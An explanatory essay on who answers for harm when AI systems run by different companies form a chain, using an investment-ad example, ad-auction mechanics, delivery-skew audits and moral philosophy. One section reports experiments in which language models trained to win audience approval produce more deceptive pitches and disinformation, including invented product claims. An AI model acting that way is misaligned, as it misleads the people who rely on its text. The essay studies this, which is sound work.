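# Who is responsible when harm comes from a chain of AI systems that each optimize their own goal

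## The chain and the parties in it

Responsibility for harm from chains of AI systems is a problem in law, ethics and economics. In such a chain, several companies each run an automated system, and the output of one system becomes the input of the next. The result can harm someone, perhaps without any company intending it. Advertisements, prices and chatbot answers can reach people this way. Each company can say, often truthfully, that its system worked as designed and that the harm came from elsewhere.

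In one example, an advertiser pays the company that trained a language model for access to it, and uses the model to write several hundred versions of an ad for an investment scheme. The advertiser uploads them to a social media company's advertising platform, which shows each version to a small number of people, keeps those that draw the most clicks and sign-ups, and chooses who will see them. An ad exchange, which auctions the chance to show an ad to a particular person at a particular moment, then places the selected versions on news sites and other pages. Some of the people who see the ad invest and lose their money. Responsibility for the losses depends heavily on whether the scheme was a fraud or a lawful but risky fund whose advertising made it sound safer than it was.

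The fraudulent version is common. People reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Investment scammers took $1.1 billion of that, often starting with an ad or a post. Real losses are probably much higher, since most victims never complain to the government. These figures cover all scams that began on social media, whether or not they used AI-written ads. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that AI-made scam content is well documented but that systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

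Some real cases resemble the example. Fortune (2025) described a scheme in which scammers used AI-generated videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen in Instagram ads to draw people into fraudulent WhatsApp groups. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Millions of these ads had appeared billions of times on users' screens in the EU, and one recurring tactic was AI-made content that impersonated public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment.

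Each automated system in the example is an optimizer, a system that adjusts its outputs to raise a measured target such as clicks, sales or revenue. Together they form a chain, a series of systems run by different parties in which each system's output becomes the next one's input. Emergent harm is harm that several systems produce together and that none of them would have produced alone, at least not to the same degree. The model provider is the company that trains a general AI model and supplies it to others. A deployer is a firm or person, such as the advertiser, that uses an AI system for its own purposes.

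### What each party optimizes, sees, changes and earns

| Party | Optimizes | Can see | Can change | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How highly people rate the model's answers | The advertiser's requests and the text that goes back | The model's training, what it refuses to write, who may have an account | A fee for use of the model |
| Advertiser | Sign-ups for each dollar of advertising | The investment itself, the ads, the overall results, who paid in | The claims, the permitted audience, the budget, whether to sell the scheme at all | The investors' money, or fees on it |
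| Advertising platform | The "total value" of the ads it shows | Users' behavior, each ad's results, the advertiser's record | Ranking, prices, the rules for advertisers | A payment for showings, clicks or other actions |
| Ad exchange | Completed sales of ad space | Bids, and some data about the page and the viewer | Who may bid, and on what terms | A cut of each sale |

The model provider is furthest from the loss. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how companies usually sell AI as a service. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the provider's computers return the result, and the provider bills for each request. Providers typically make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend. Some now watch more closely. Bengio and colleagues list monitoring user interactions among the safeguards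 that help developers cut off malicious users, but add that some misuse is hard to detect. A fraudulent request for three hundred investment ads is likely to be hard to detect, because it can look the same whether or not the fund exists.

The language model is an optimizer in a weaker sense than the other systems. Its provider tuned it in advance to give answers that people approve of, and it receives no data on which ads drew clicks. If the advertiser feeds those results back and asks for more versions like the most successful ads, click rates also shape what the model writes.

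The advertiser knows better than anyone else in the chain whether the promised returns are real. On the platform, it sets a goal and a budget, and according to Facebook's developer documentation, it can also choose what to pay for, such as showings or clicks. The platform, not the advertiser, automatically chooses which people within the audience the advertiser allows will see the ad, a process called delivery optimization.

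Meta explains this choice on an Instagram help page, *How Instagram ads use machine learning*. The ad with the highest total value wins the auction. Total value depends on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's overall quality, so the highest bid can lose. If two ads have equal bids and quality scores, the one this person is more likely to act on wins. Whether acting on the ad would be good for the person counts only if the quality score happens to capture it.

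A platform may know a lot about its advertisers. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, in an article included on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Before each auction, Meta's systems estimated the odds that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta banned advertisers only when the estimate reached 95%. Likely scammers below that line could stay but had to pay more to win an auction, a policy Meta called "penalty bids". A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders could collect more than 500. Because Meta personalized ads, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them.

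In the same documents, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower, but declined to give it. He also said that the penalty bids had reduced scam reports and, slightly, ad revenue. Although he disputed the estimate, his defense of the penalty bids implies that Meta scored advertisers for fraud and kept selling ads to some it suspected.

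The ad exchange can see much less. A summary of a US antitrust ruling, published on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describes exchanges as marketplaces that can collect and rank bids from many buying tools almost instantly. An exchange can refuse a bidder, but it has little time to investigate what is behind an ad, and it earns its cut whether or not it does.

### Defect, misuse and combination

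Three quite different things could have gone wrong in the example, and discussions of AI harm often fail to distinguish them. The people who lost money would give much the same account in each case.

One party's component may be defective. Suppose the language model invents a regulator's approval that the advertiser never mentioned, and the ad runs with that claim. The model should not do this in any setting, so the model is what needs repair. Identifying the defective component can still be difficult. Cobbe and colleagues point out that faults spread through the systems that depend on the faulty one. For example, if a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application built on it inherits the bias. The companies downstream may notice nothing until their own product goes wrong, and even then may struggle to tell where the problem began.

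One party may also misuse components that work properly. The advertiser knows that the fund does not exist, while the model writes competent copy, the platform finds interested people and the exchange runs a fair auction. The FTC points out that a scammer who buys ads can use the platforms' tools to target people by age, interests or shopping habits, just as a real business can. Here the advertiser intended the harm, but it is still unclear how much the other parties knew and what they should have done about it.

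In the remaining case, every component meets its own target and the combination causes the harm. Suppose the fund is lawful but risky, and six of the model's three hundred versions make it sound safer than it is. If the platform showed all the versions equally, those six would make up 2% of what people saw. But they draw the most clicks, because a safe high return is attractive, so the platform's testing moves nearly the whole budget to them. Delivery optimization then directs them to the people most likely to respond, who may well be anxious about money and least able to afford a loss. The exchange repeats the result across other sites.

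Nobody in this story chose to show the most misleading ad to the most vulnerable people. If the advertiser had written a single careful ad, the platform would have had nothing misleading to select. If the platform had shown the three hundred versions without selecting among them, the misleading ones would have stayed rare and reached a more ordinary audience. This is emergent harm, which tests of each separate part could easily miss. Cobbe and colleagues note that statistical guarantees for separate systems may fail once someone connects them, and that the makers may have tested each part against different threats. The story is invented, but experiments on ad delivery and on competing language models have reproduced parts of it.

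Real events tend to have mixed causes. The scammers in Horwitz's reporting misused Meta's tools, while the personalization system, working as intended, sent more scam ads to people who had already clicked on one. The usual categories do not help much with such cases. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse and defects fit the first two categories well enough, but the systemic risks they discuss concern labor markets and human autonomy, so harm from a combination of working systems does not clearly fit any of the three.

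### Algorithmic supply chains

Cobbe and colleagues, who study law and computer science at Cambridge and University College London, probably give the fullest account of how such chains are organized. Earlier writers on accountability mostly looked at one organization at a time and asked which of its many people answered for a system (the problem of "many hands"). Cobbe and colleagues argue that a single organization is now the wrong unit to study, because software developers assemble products from services that other companies run, so what a product does depends on several organizations at once.

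Data connects these organizations. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. Each company does something the next one needs, but the companies need not have agreed on a common purpose or even know of each other. The route can also change each time, because one system's output may determine which system receives the data next. Sometimes the full list of participants is clear only after the outcome. In ad auctions, for example, two people who see the same investment ad on the same day may have received it through different companies.

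Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a participant can see of the chain. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing about the connections beyond them. The model provider knows the advertiser as an account holder and may guess that the ads will run on social media. It will probably never learn of the exchange, and is even less likely to learn of the news site or the person reading it. This makes it much harder to assess risks in advance, because a good assessment requires knowing both how the model was made and how people will use it, and often no single company knows both.

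Brown (2023) warns that even companies serving the public directly may lack the power, access or ability to deal with every risk. The warning appears in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

Tracing harm back to its source is no easier. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe that AI systems increasingly take other systems' outputs as their inputs, and that these outputs carry no reliable mark of origin. Two sources can produce the same output, so a line such as "steady returns in uncertain times" could have come from any of a dozen models or from a copywriter.

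The participants also differ greatly in power. A customer may depend on a provider for its whole product, while the provider has many other customers and can dictate the contract. Cobbe and colleagues see supply chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each of which may appear at several points in the same chain. In advertising, for example, a federal court found Google liable in April 2025 for unlawfully holding monopoly power in two adjoining markets, ad exchanges and the software websites use to manage their ad space, according to a court filing by the US Department of Justice. Google also sells access to AI models.

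A company that owns several links in a chain could in principle combine what it knows at each one, and would then see more of the chain than a small advertiser can. This complicates the claim that nobody has a full view. Cobbe and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis and did not measure how much any company can see. Whether companies combine their knowledge this way could differ from chain to chain.

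### Blame, liability and duty

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. Blame is a moral judgment that someone acted wrongly. Legal liability is an obligation to answer for harm that has already happened, usually by paying the victim. A duty to prevent harm applies beforehand, and a company can breach it before anyone has proved a loss.

A party is often responsible in one of these senses but not another. An honest advertiser whose model invented a false claim may owe compensation while deserving little blame. The European Commission's case against Meta concerns prevention. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not properly assess the risk of scam ads or take effective measures against it. If the Commission confirms this after hearing Meta's reply, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It does not have to show that a particular ad cost a particular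 person money, and the fine would not repay anyone who lost their savings. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish further among recourse, which stops a harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which reduces it before it occurs. The defrauded investor mostly wants reparation, and the next potential victim needs prevention.

Negligence is a legal standard that makes a party liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if the party took reasonable care, but both standards require proof that the party caused the harm. In a negligence case, for example, a court might ask whether a careful platform would keep selling ads to an advertiser it thought 90% likely to be a fraud. The court would not need to ask this under strict liability.

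Economists analyze the same facts using the concept of an externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on others and that the party does not pay. The investors' losses are an externality of the advertising because the price of a click does not include them. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as a market failure that leaves AI developers with too little incentive to reduce harm.

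Victims can sue under tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and contract law, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether existing liability frameworks can deal adequately with harm from AI. Harm is difficult to trace to a specific design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The growing use of AI agents that work with little human oversight adds to the uncertainty.

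*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability law assumes fairly stable technology, traceable causes and identifiable human decisions, and that both negligence and strict liability are structurally inadequate where these are missing. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) accepts that it is difficult to prove each company's share of a harm when one supplies data, a second trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. But where the harm was plainly foreseeable, it attributes the victim's difficulty to a lack of evidence rather than a flaw in the legal concept of causation.

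The investment ad shows why the disagreement matters. If the model invented the regulator's approval, or the platform ignored its own fraud score, the four companies' records would probably reveal it, and better access to evidence would help a lot in establishing who is responsible. But if the harm came from the combination of systems, the same records might show that all four worked as intended.

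## How separate targets combine into harm

In the lawful version of the investment ad, the most misleading wording was shown to the people most likely to respond to it. This can happen because the advertising auction favors ads that people are likely to act on.

### How an auction ranks ads

Whenever someone scrolls to a spot where an ad could appear, the platform holds an auction for it. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps at Meta, where they worked. The system collects the ads whose permitted audience includes this person, puts them through several stages of ranking, and picks the one with the highest total value. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the formula:

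total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a sign-up. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will take that action. Multiplying the two gives the value to the advertiser of showing the ad once. The quality score represents the user's interests. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), it reflects past user feedback and whether the content is appropriate.

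To illustrate the formula's effect with invented numbers, suppose the risky fund competes for one person's attention with an index fund, a cheap fund that follows the stock market.

| Ad | Bid per sign-up | Predicted chance of sign-up | Bid × chance | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | $15 | 0.5% | 7.5¢ | 2¢ | 9.5¢ |
| Risky fund, careful wording | $10 | 0.5% | 5¢ | 2¢ | 7¢ |
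| Risky fund, misleading wording | $10 | 1% | 10¢ | 1¢ | 11¢ |

The risky fund loses with careful wording but wins with misleading wording, even though the index fund bid 50% more and the platform gave the misleading ad half the quality score. The index fund would beat the misleading ad only if that ad's quality score fell below minus half a cent.

The misleading ad is also cheaper to run. In a generalized second-price auction, the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have kept its place. Under this rule, the misleading ad would cost $8.50 per sign-up, whereas the careful one would have needed a bid of $15 just to tie with the index fund. *UGR* (2026) describes an online shopping system that uses the same rule and ranks ads together with ordinary recommendations. Facebook similarly told advertisers that more relevant ads cost less to deliver, according to guidance from the time quoted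 in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). An advertiser therefore gets a discount for wording that people respond to, whether they respond because the offer is good or because the claim is false.

Other platforms use similar factors. According to Google's *The ad auction*, the ranking of its search ads depends mainly on the bid, the quality of the ad and website, minimum thresholds, the competition and the context of the search.

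Even the bid may come from the platform, since a Facebook advertiser can set a budget and let Facebook bid on its behalf. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out that Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula and that advertisers cannot see the values. An honest advertiser therefore cannot tell from its own records why its ad reached mostly one kind of person.

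Past auctions can also affect later ones. *UGR* warns that records of what people saw reflect both their preferences and which advertisers paid to reach them. A ranking system that learns from those records can mistake the effect of an old bid for a user preference.

### Skewed audiences from neutral advertisers

An advertiser may allow every adult in the country to see its ad and still reach a lopsided audience. One reason is that rival advertisers may compete harder for women's attention than for men's. If they push the winning total to 8 cents for women but only 6 cents for men, an ad with a total of 7 cents will reach men and miss women. This can happen without the advertiser asking for it or the platform predicting anything about men and women.

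Ali and colleagues tested this in 2019 by running the same Facebook ad, aimed at the same audience, with daily budgets ranging from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached with very low budgets, but less than 45% with high budgets. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad was open to all US users. Earlier researchers had found that ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click on them. They suspected that women were more expensive to reach, which fits the 2019 results.

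The other reason is the platform's own prediction of who will respond. To isolate it, Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they all faced the same competition. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. When the ads contained only a link, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but adding the image produced the large gap.

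The gap very probably arose because Facebook classified the images automatically and chose the audience on that basis before it had any responses. Ali and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that the system was instead following users' early clicks, such as men clicking on the bodybuilding ad in its first hour. When they swapped the pictures in the middle of a run, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at about the same rates as before. They also made pictures that were 98% transparent, which software could still read but people saw as blank white squares and so could not react to. Among all US users, the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the invisible pictures of stereotypically female subjects. These shares were roughly the same as for the visible versions.

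A skewed audience for cosmetics ads probably does little damage, and Ali and colleagues do not claim that every skew is wrong, but skews in job and housing ads are more serious. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job with five different pictures each. The combined audience for the five lumberjack ads was over 90% men and over 70% white, while that for the five janitor ads was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others reached one that was as little as 51% Black. Facebook did not report race, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, taking white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. They repeated the housing test with the areas reversed to rule out differences between places as the cause.

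These were the researchers' own ads, so the percentages do not describe lumberjack or housing ads in general. But the study shows that an advertiser could target everyone equally and still get a heavily skewed result.

Facebook could reply that more men than women in the audience may have had the right background for a lumber job, and that the system's delivery merely reflected this. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed the experiment in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* to meet this objection. They advertised pairs of real jobs that needed similar qualifications, at employers whose existing staff differed in gender makeup. For example, 98% of delivery drivers at Domino's were men, while more than half of those at the grocery service Instacart were women. They also paired software engineers at Nvidia with software engineers at Netflix, and sales staff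 at a car dealer with sales staff at a jeweler. They ran both ads in a pair at the same time, with neutral wording and pictures, and targeted the same roughly gender-balanced audience.

Someone qualified to deliver pizza is presumably qualified to deliver groceries, so differences in qualifications should not have affected who saw the ads. In all nine comparisons on Facebook (three pairs of jobs, each tested on three audiences), relatively more women saw the ad from the employer or industry that already had more women, and the gap was statistically significant. The design does not rule out that women were more interested in the Instacart job. Imana and colleagues would not accept that as an excuse, because US law makes an exception for genuine job qualifications, which do not include a group's tendency to click on an ad.

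The same researchers later found a similar pattern in education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired each ad for a for-profit college with one for a public university. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and earlier studies had linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults. The colleges in each pair offered online degrees and were not very selective, and the first round of ads used only logos or pictures of the campus. In all six comparisons, Black users made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college, and in five the difference was statistically significant. By then Meta had a system for evening out the audiences of housing, job and credit ads, but it did not cover education.

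A further test included ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for one of them, DeVry University's ad, was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the public university's ad. That gap is much smaller than the ones in the 2019 job ads, but it may still matter because enrolling in the wrong college can leave a student in debt for years.

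All of these researchers placed their own ads. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) studied ads that real advertisers showed to real people, which is closer to the case of the investment ad. They recorded the Facebook ads that 132 people saw over three months each in 2021 and 2022, and sorted more than 32,000 of them into categories. For the median participant, about 10% of ads were deceptive, clickbait, prohibited by Facebook, or on sensitive subjects such as gambling. Some participants saw more than three times that share. Older people were more likely to see deceptive ads and clickbait.

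Advertisers left 22% of the problematic ads untargeted, making them available to every adult in the US. The audiences for untargeted ads were still skewed, which suggests that delivery played a part. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the panel was small, covered only desktop computers, and did not hold competition between advertisers constant. Honest advertisers could have bid more for younger people, leaving older people with more of the bad ads even if Facebook's predictions were the same for both age groups.

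### When the message adapts too

The ads in the delivery experiments stayed as people had written them, but the advertiser in the investment example can also feed the results back to a language model, which then changes the wording. El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of feedback in *Moloch's Bargain*.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 fictional people with different biographies. Each of them read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the messages.

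El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more like it. They discarded the losing message. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but both methods rewarded messages only for winning the audience's preference, not for accuracy.

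The work is best known for its summary of the results: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair measure different things. The first is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%. "6.3% more sales" therefore means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time, though no one bought anything. The second is the relative increase in the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as harmful, a share that usually started low.

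The sales and election pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. The table keeps each model and method together.

| Setting | Model and training method | Wins against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
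| Elections: disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The sales result looks fragile. An increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three extra misleading pitches in a thousand. Across three runs of the check, GPT-4o flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, a wider spread than the increase. The social media result for Qwen is much more robust, with about 31 extra disinformation posts in a thousand and little variation between runs. But Llama gained engagement in the same setting while spreading less disinformation, so higher engagement does not always require more disinformation.

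El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience, described not by biography but by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. On average, misleading sales pitches rose by 18.0% and populist campaign rhetoric by 19.3%, while election disinformation did not change. Social media disinformation rose by an average of 9.2%, compared with 71.1% for the first audience. It seems fairly likely that training a model to win can make it less honest, but how much depends heavily on the model and on who is judging.

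One example resembles what could happen with the investment ad. The untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning what it was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model's pitch included a claim of "high-quality materials". After text feedback, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention. An advertiser who looked only at the results would conclude that the pitch had improved.

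A simulated audience cannot show whether people would have bought the watch case, found out what it was made of, returned it and avoided the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check claims against outside knowledge and punish invented ones, which might reduce the problem. The simulated audience may also have favored a writing style that language models tend to rate highly. To test this, El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least when they have no money at stake. It gives little evidence about whether real buyers would keep rewarding the false claims.

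The competing sellers in these simulations raise a related problem, since rivals can cause harm together without forming a chain. Suppose two online shops each use software that adjusts prices to raise the shop's profit. If each program quickly matches the other's price cuts, neither shop gains by cutting prices, and both may settle on a high price without agreeing to it. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. The two firms' parts are easier to compare than those in an advertising chain because both firms do the same thing to the same customers. In an advertising chain, one firm writes the ad, another selects it and a third places it, so there is no common measure of what each contributed.

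### Whose choice changes the outcome

The most useful experiments for assigning responsibility change one party's choice and leave the others alone. In the 2021 job audit, Imana and colleagues varied the platform by advertising the same pairs of jobs on LinkedIn and Facebook. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant gap between men and women, and the ninth was barely significant. The LinkedIn samples were sometimes small, and the researchers could not infer gender for between 31% and 44% of the people reached, so they might have missed a modest skew. Still, the contrast with Facebook suggests that advertising these jobs online does not inevitably produce a large skew.

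The advertiser's choices also matter. In their main experiment, Imana and colleagues asked Facebook for conversions, meaning people likely to take an action such as applying. When they repeated it asking only for reach, meaning as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine were still statistically significant. They conclude that the platform is responsible for the skew that remains under reach, and that responsibility for the extra skew under conversions is open to dispute. An employer who asks for likely applicants has asked Facebook to guess who they are, but Facebook decides how to make the guess.

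Pictures had a similar effect in the education audit. Imana and colleagues replaced the logos with images from the colleges' own ads, showing a Black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public one. The racial gap for one pair of colleges then grew from 7 to 11 percentage points. The colleges chose those pictures and Meta's system used them to decide who should see the ads, so neither choice alone accounts for the 11-point gap.

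Model providers also have some influence, although there is less evidence for it. El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's paid service and found that OpenAI blocked the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement. A provider can refuse such training only on its own service. El and Zou did their main experiments on open models, which anyone can download and retrain without asking the provider.

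None of these experiments covers the whole chain. El and Zou's experiment had no auction, and the delivery audits used fixed ads. It is therefore unclear how much worse the outcome would be if a model learned from a platform's results while the platform learned from the model's ads. The size of each party's effect would probably depend on what the others were doing.

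## Moral responsibility when many parties contribute

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if that person helped cause it, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. In the lawful version of the investment ad, every company can dispute at least one of these conditions. The model provider did not know how risky the fund was, the advertiser did not choose who saw the ad, the platform did not write it, and the ad exchange neither wrote nor selected it.

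### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) wrote that so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which he called the problem of many hands. Common responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organization as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether the official acted willingly. An official might respond to the first question by arguing that someone else would have done the same thing anyway, and to the second by pleading ignorance or a lack of choice.

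The officials Thompson discusses worked for the same government, but the four companies behind the investment ad have no common superior who could be blamed.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) later revisited for machine learning. Two of them are many hands and bugs. Bugs are a barrier because developers can avoid responsibility by treating errors as an unavoidable part of software. If the model invents a regulator's approval for the fund, its provider can correctly point out that all language models sometimes make things up, but that is also a reason for someone to check the text before the ad runs.

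People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. A platform's spokesman might say that the algorithm chose the audience, although people at the platform chose what the algorithm would maximize. Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where companies keep the rights to their software and the income from it but take no responsibility for the damage it does. In the investment example, all four companies earn money from the ad, and their contracts may well disclaim responsibility for what happens to the people who see it.

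When the harm comes from the combination of systems, no one can blame a bug, since nothing malfunctioned. The main barrier to accountability is then the problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

### Missing control and divided control

A separate worry about AI can look like the problem of many contributors. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of learning machines can no longer predict, even in principle, what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody is responsible.

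This gap arises because control is missing, so it could open even with a single company and a single machine. In the investment ad, control is mostly divided rather than missing. The advertiser could have read all three hundred versions and deleted the six misleading ones. The platform could have limited how far it shifted the budget toward the ads with the most clicks. Imana and colleagues' study of job ads showed that such choices can change who sees an ad.

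The platform also lacked some control, since nobody there could have predicted that a particular retired teacher would see a particular version. But people can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each instance. A platform that selects ads by how many sign-ups they bring can expect attractive exaggerations to do well, especially now that researchers have published experiments on the subject. Matthias's argument is therefore a weaker excuse than it might seem, and is strongest when the kind of harm is new as well as the details.

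### Judging each company's own act

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises the current on every victim's machine by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, but no victim would have noticed if any one torturer had stayed at home. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own.

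This principle is hardly needed to hold the advertiser and the platform responsible, because each made a large difference. It matters more for the websites that carried the ad. Suppose that someone invests after seeing the ad on twenty news sites, but would also have invested after seeing it on nineteen. Then no single site's showing of the ad changed the outcome. On Parfit's view this does not clear the sites, although the version of the principle he applied to such groups also requires each member to know what the group is doing. The operator of a site that received the ad automatically from an exchange probably did not know this.

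One objection is that if an act changes nothing, no one seems to have a reason to avoid it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan offered a reply in 2011 that does not rely on sets of acts. Some number of showings must have been enough to persuade the investor, and a site operator who does not know that number cannot rule out that their own showing was decisive. If the investor stands to lose $10,000 and the showing has a 1 in 20 chance of tipping the decision, the expected harm is $500, presumably much more than the operator earned from the ad. This reply is weaker if the operator knows that the investor had already seen the ad far more often than necessary, so Parfit's principle is still needed in that case.

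In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people can be responsible for a harm because they took part in the collective act that caused it, even if they didn't want the harm or make a difference to it. Thousands of airmen joined in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and probably few of them individually affected how many people died. Kutz held that each was still accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part in it.

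Whether companies that only trade with each other share a project in this sense depends on what they have agreed to do. The model provider sells the same service to many customers and has no particular interest in whether this fund finds investors. The exchange sells the ad space to whoever wins the auction. It would be a stretch to say that either company has joined the advertiser's campaign. But when the advertiser asks for sign-ups, the platform looks for people who are likely to sign up, shows them the ad and charges for doing so. The platform and the advertiser are jointly trying to get these people to sign up, and the losses result from those sign-ups.

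The platform could object that its purpose was only to serve ads. If that objection succeeded, any company could avoid complicity by describing its purpose narrowly enough. The best reply is probably to judge the company by what it did, including the goal it accepted from the advertiser and what it charged for, and to give little weight to its own description. Even so, Kutz's account covers only part of the chain. He accepted that drivers whose exhaust adds up to air pollution have no common project, and he offered only a weaker basis for holding them accountable. The model provider and the exchange are more like the drivers than the airmen.

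### Treating a group as an agent

If individual contributions are hard to judge, it may be better to blame the group. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. A group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can form a judgment about the options, and has enough control to act on that judgment. Many companies meet these conditions.

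One argument for treating a company as more than its members relies on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers at the platform must decide whether to run the investment ad, and company policy is to run it only if the answers to three questions are all yes.

| | Is the fund lawful? | Are the claims accurate? | Is the audience suitable? | Should the ad run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
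| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the policy |

All three managers think the ad should not run. But if the company takes a majority vote on each question and then applies its policy, the ad runs. Pettit claimed that in such a case the company is responsible, though possibly none of its members are. Braham and van Hees (2009) note in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that he called this a "problem of no hands".

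A chain of separate companies fails List and Pettit's test. No board or procedure considers the investment ad as a whole and decides whether it should reach the public. The companies respond to one another's prices and bids, and a market can produce a result this way without anyone judging it. A company that owns several links is a partial exception, because it could form a judgment about its own part of the chain.

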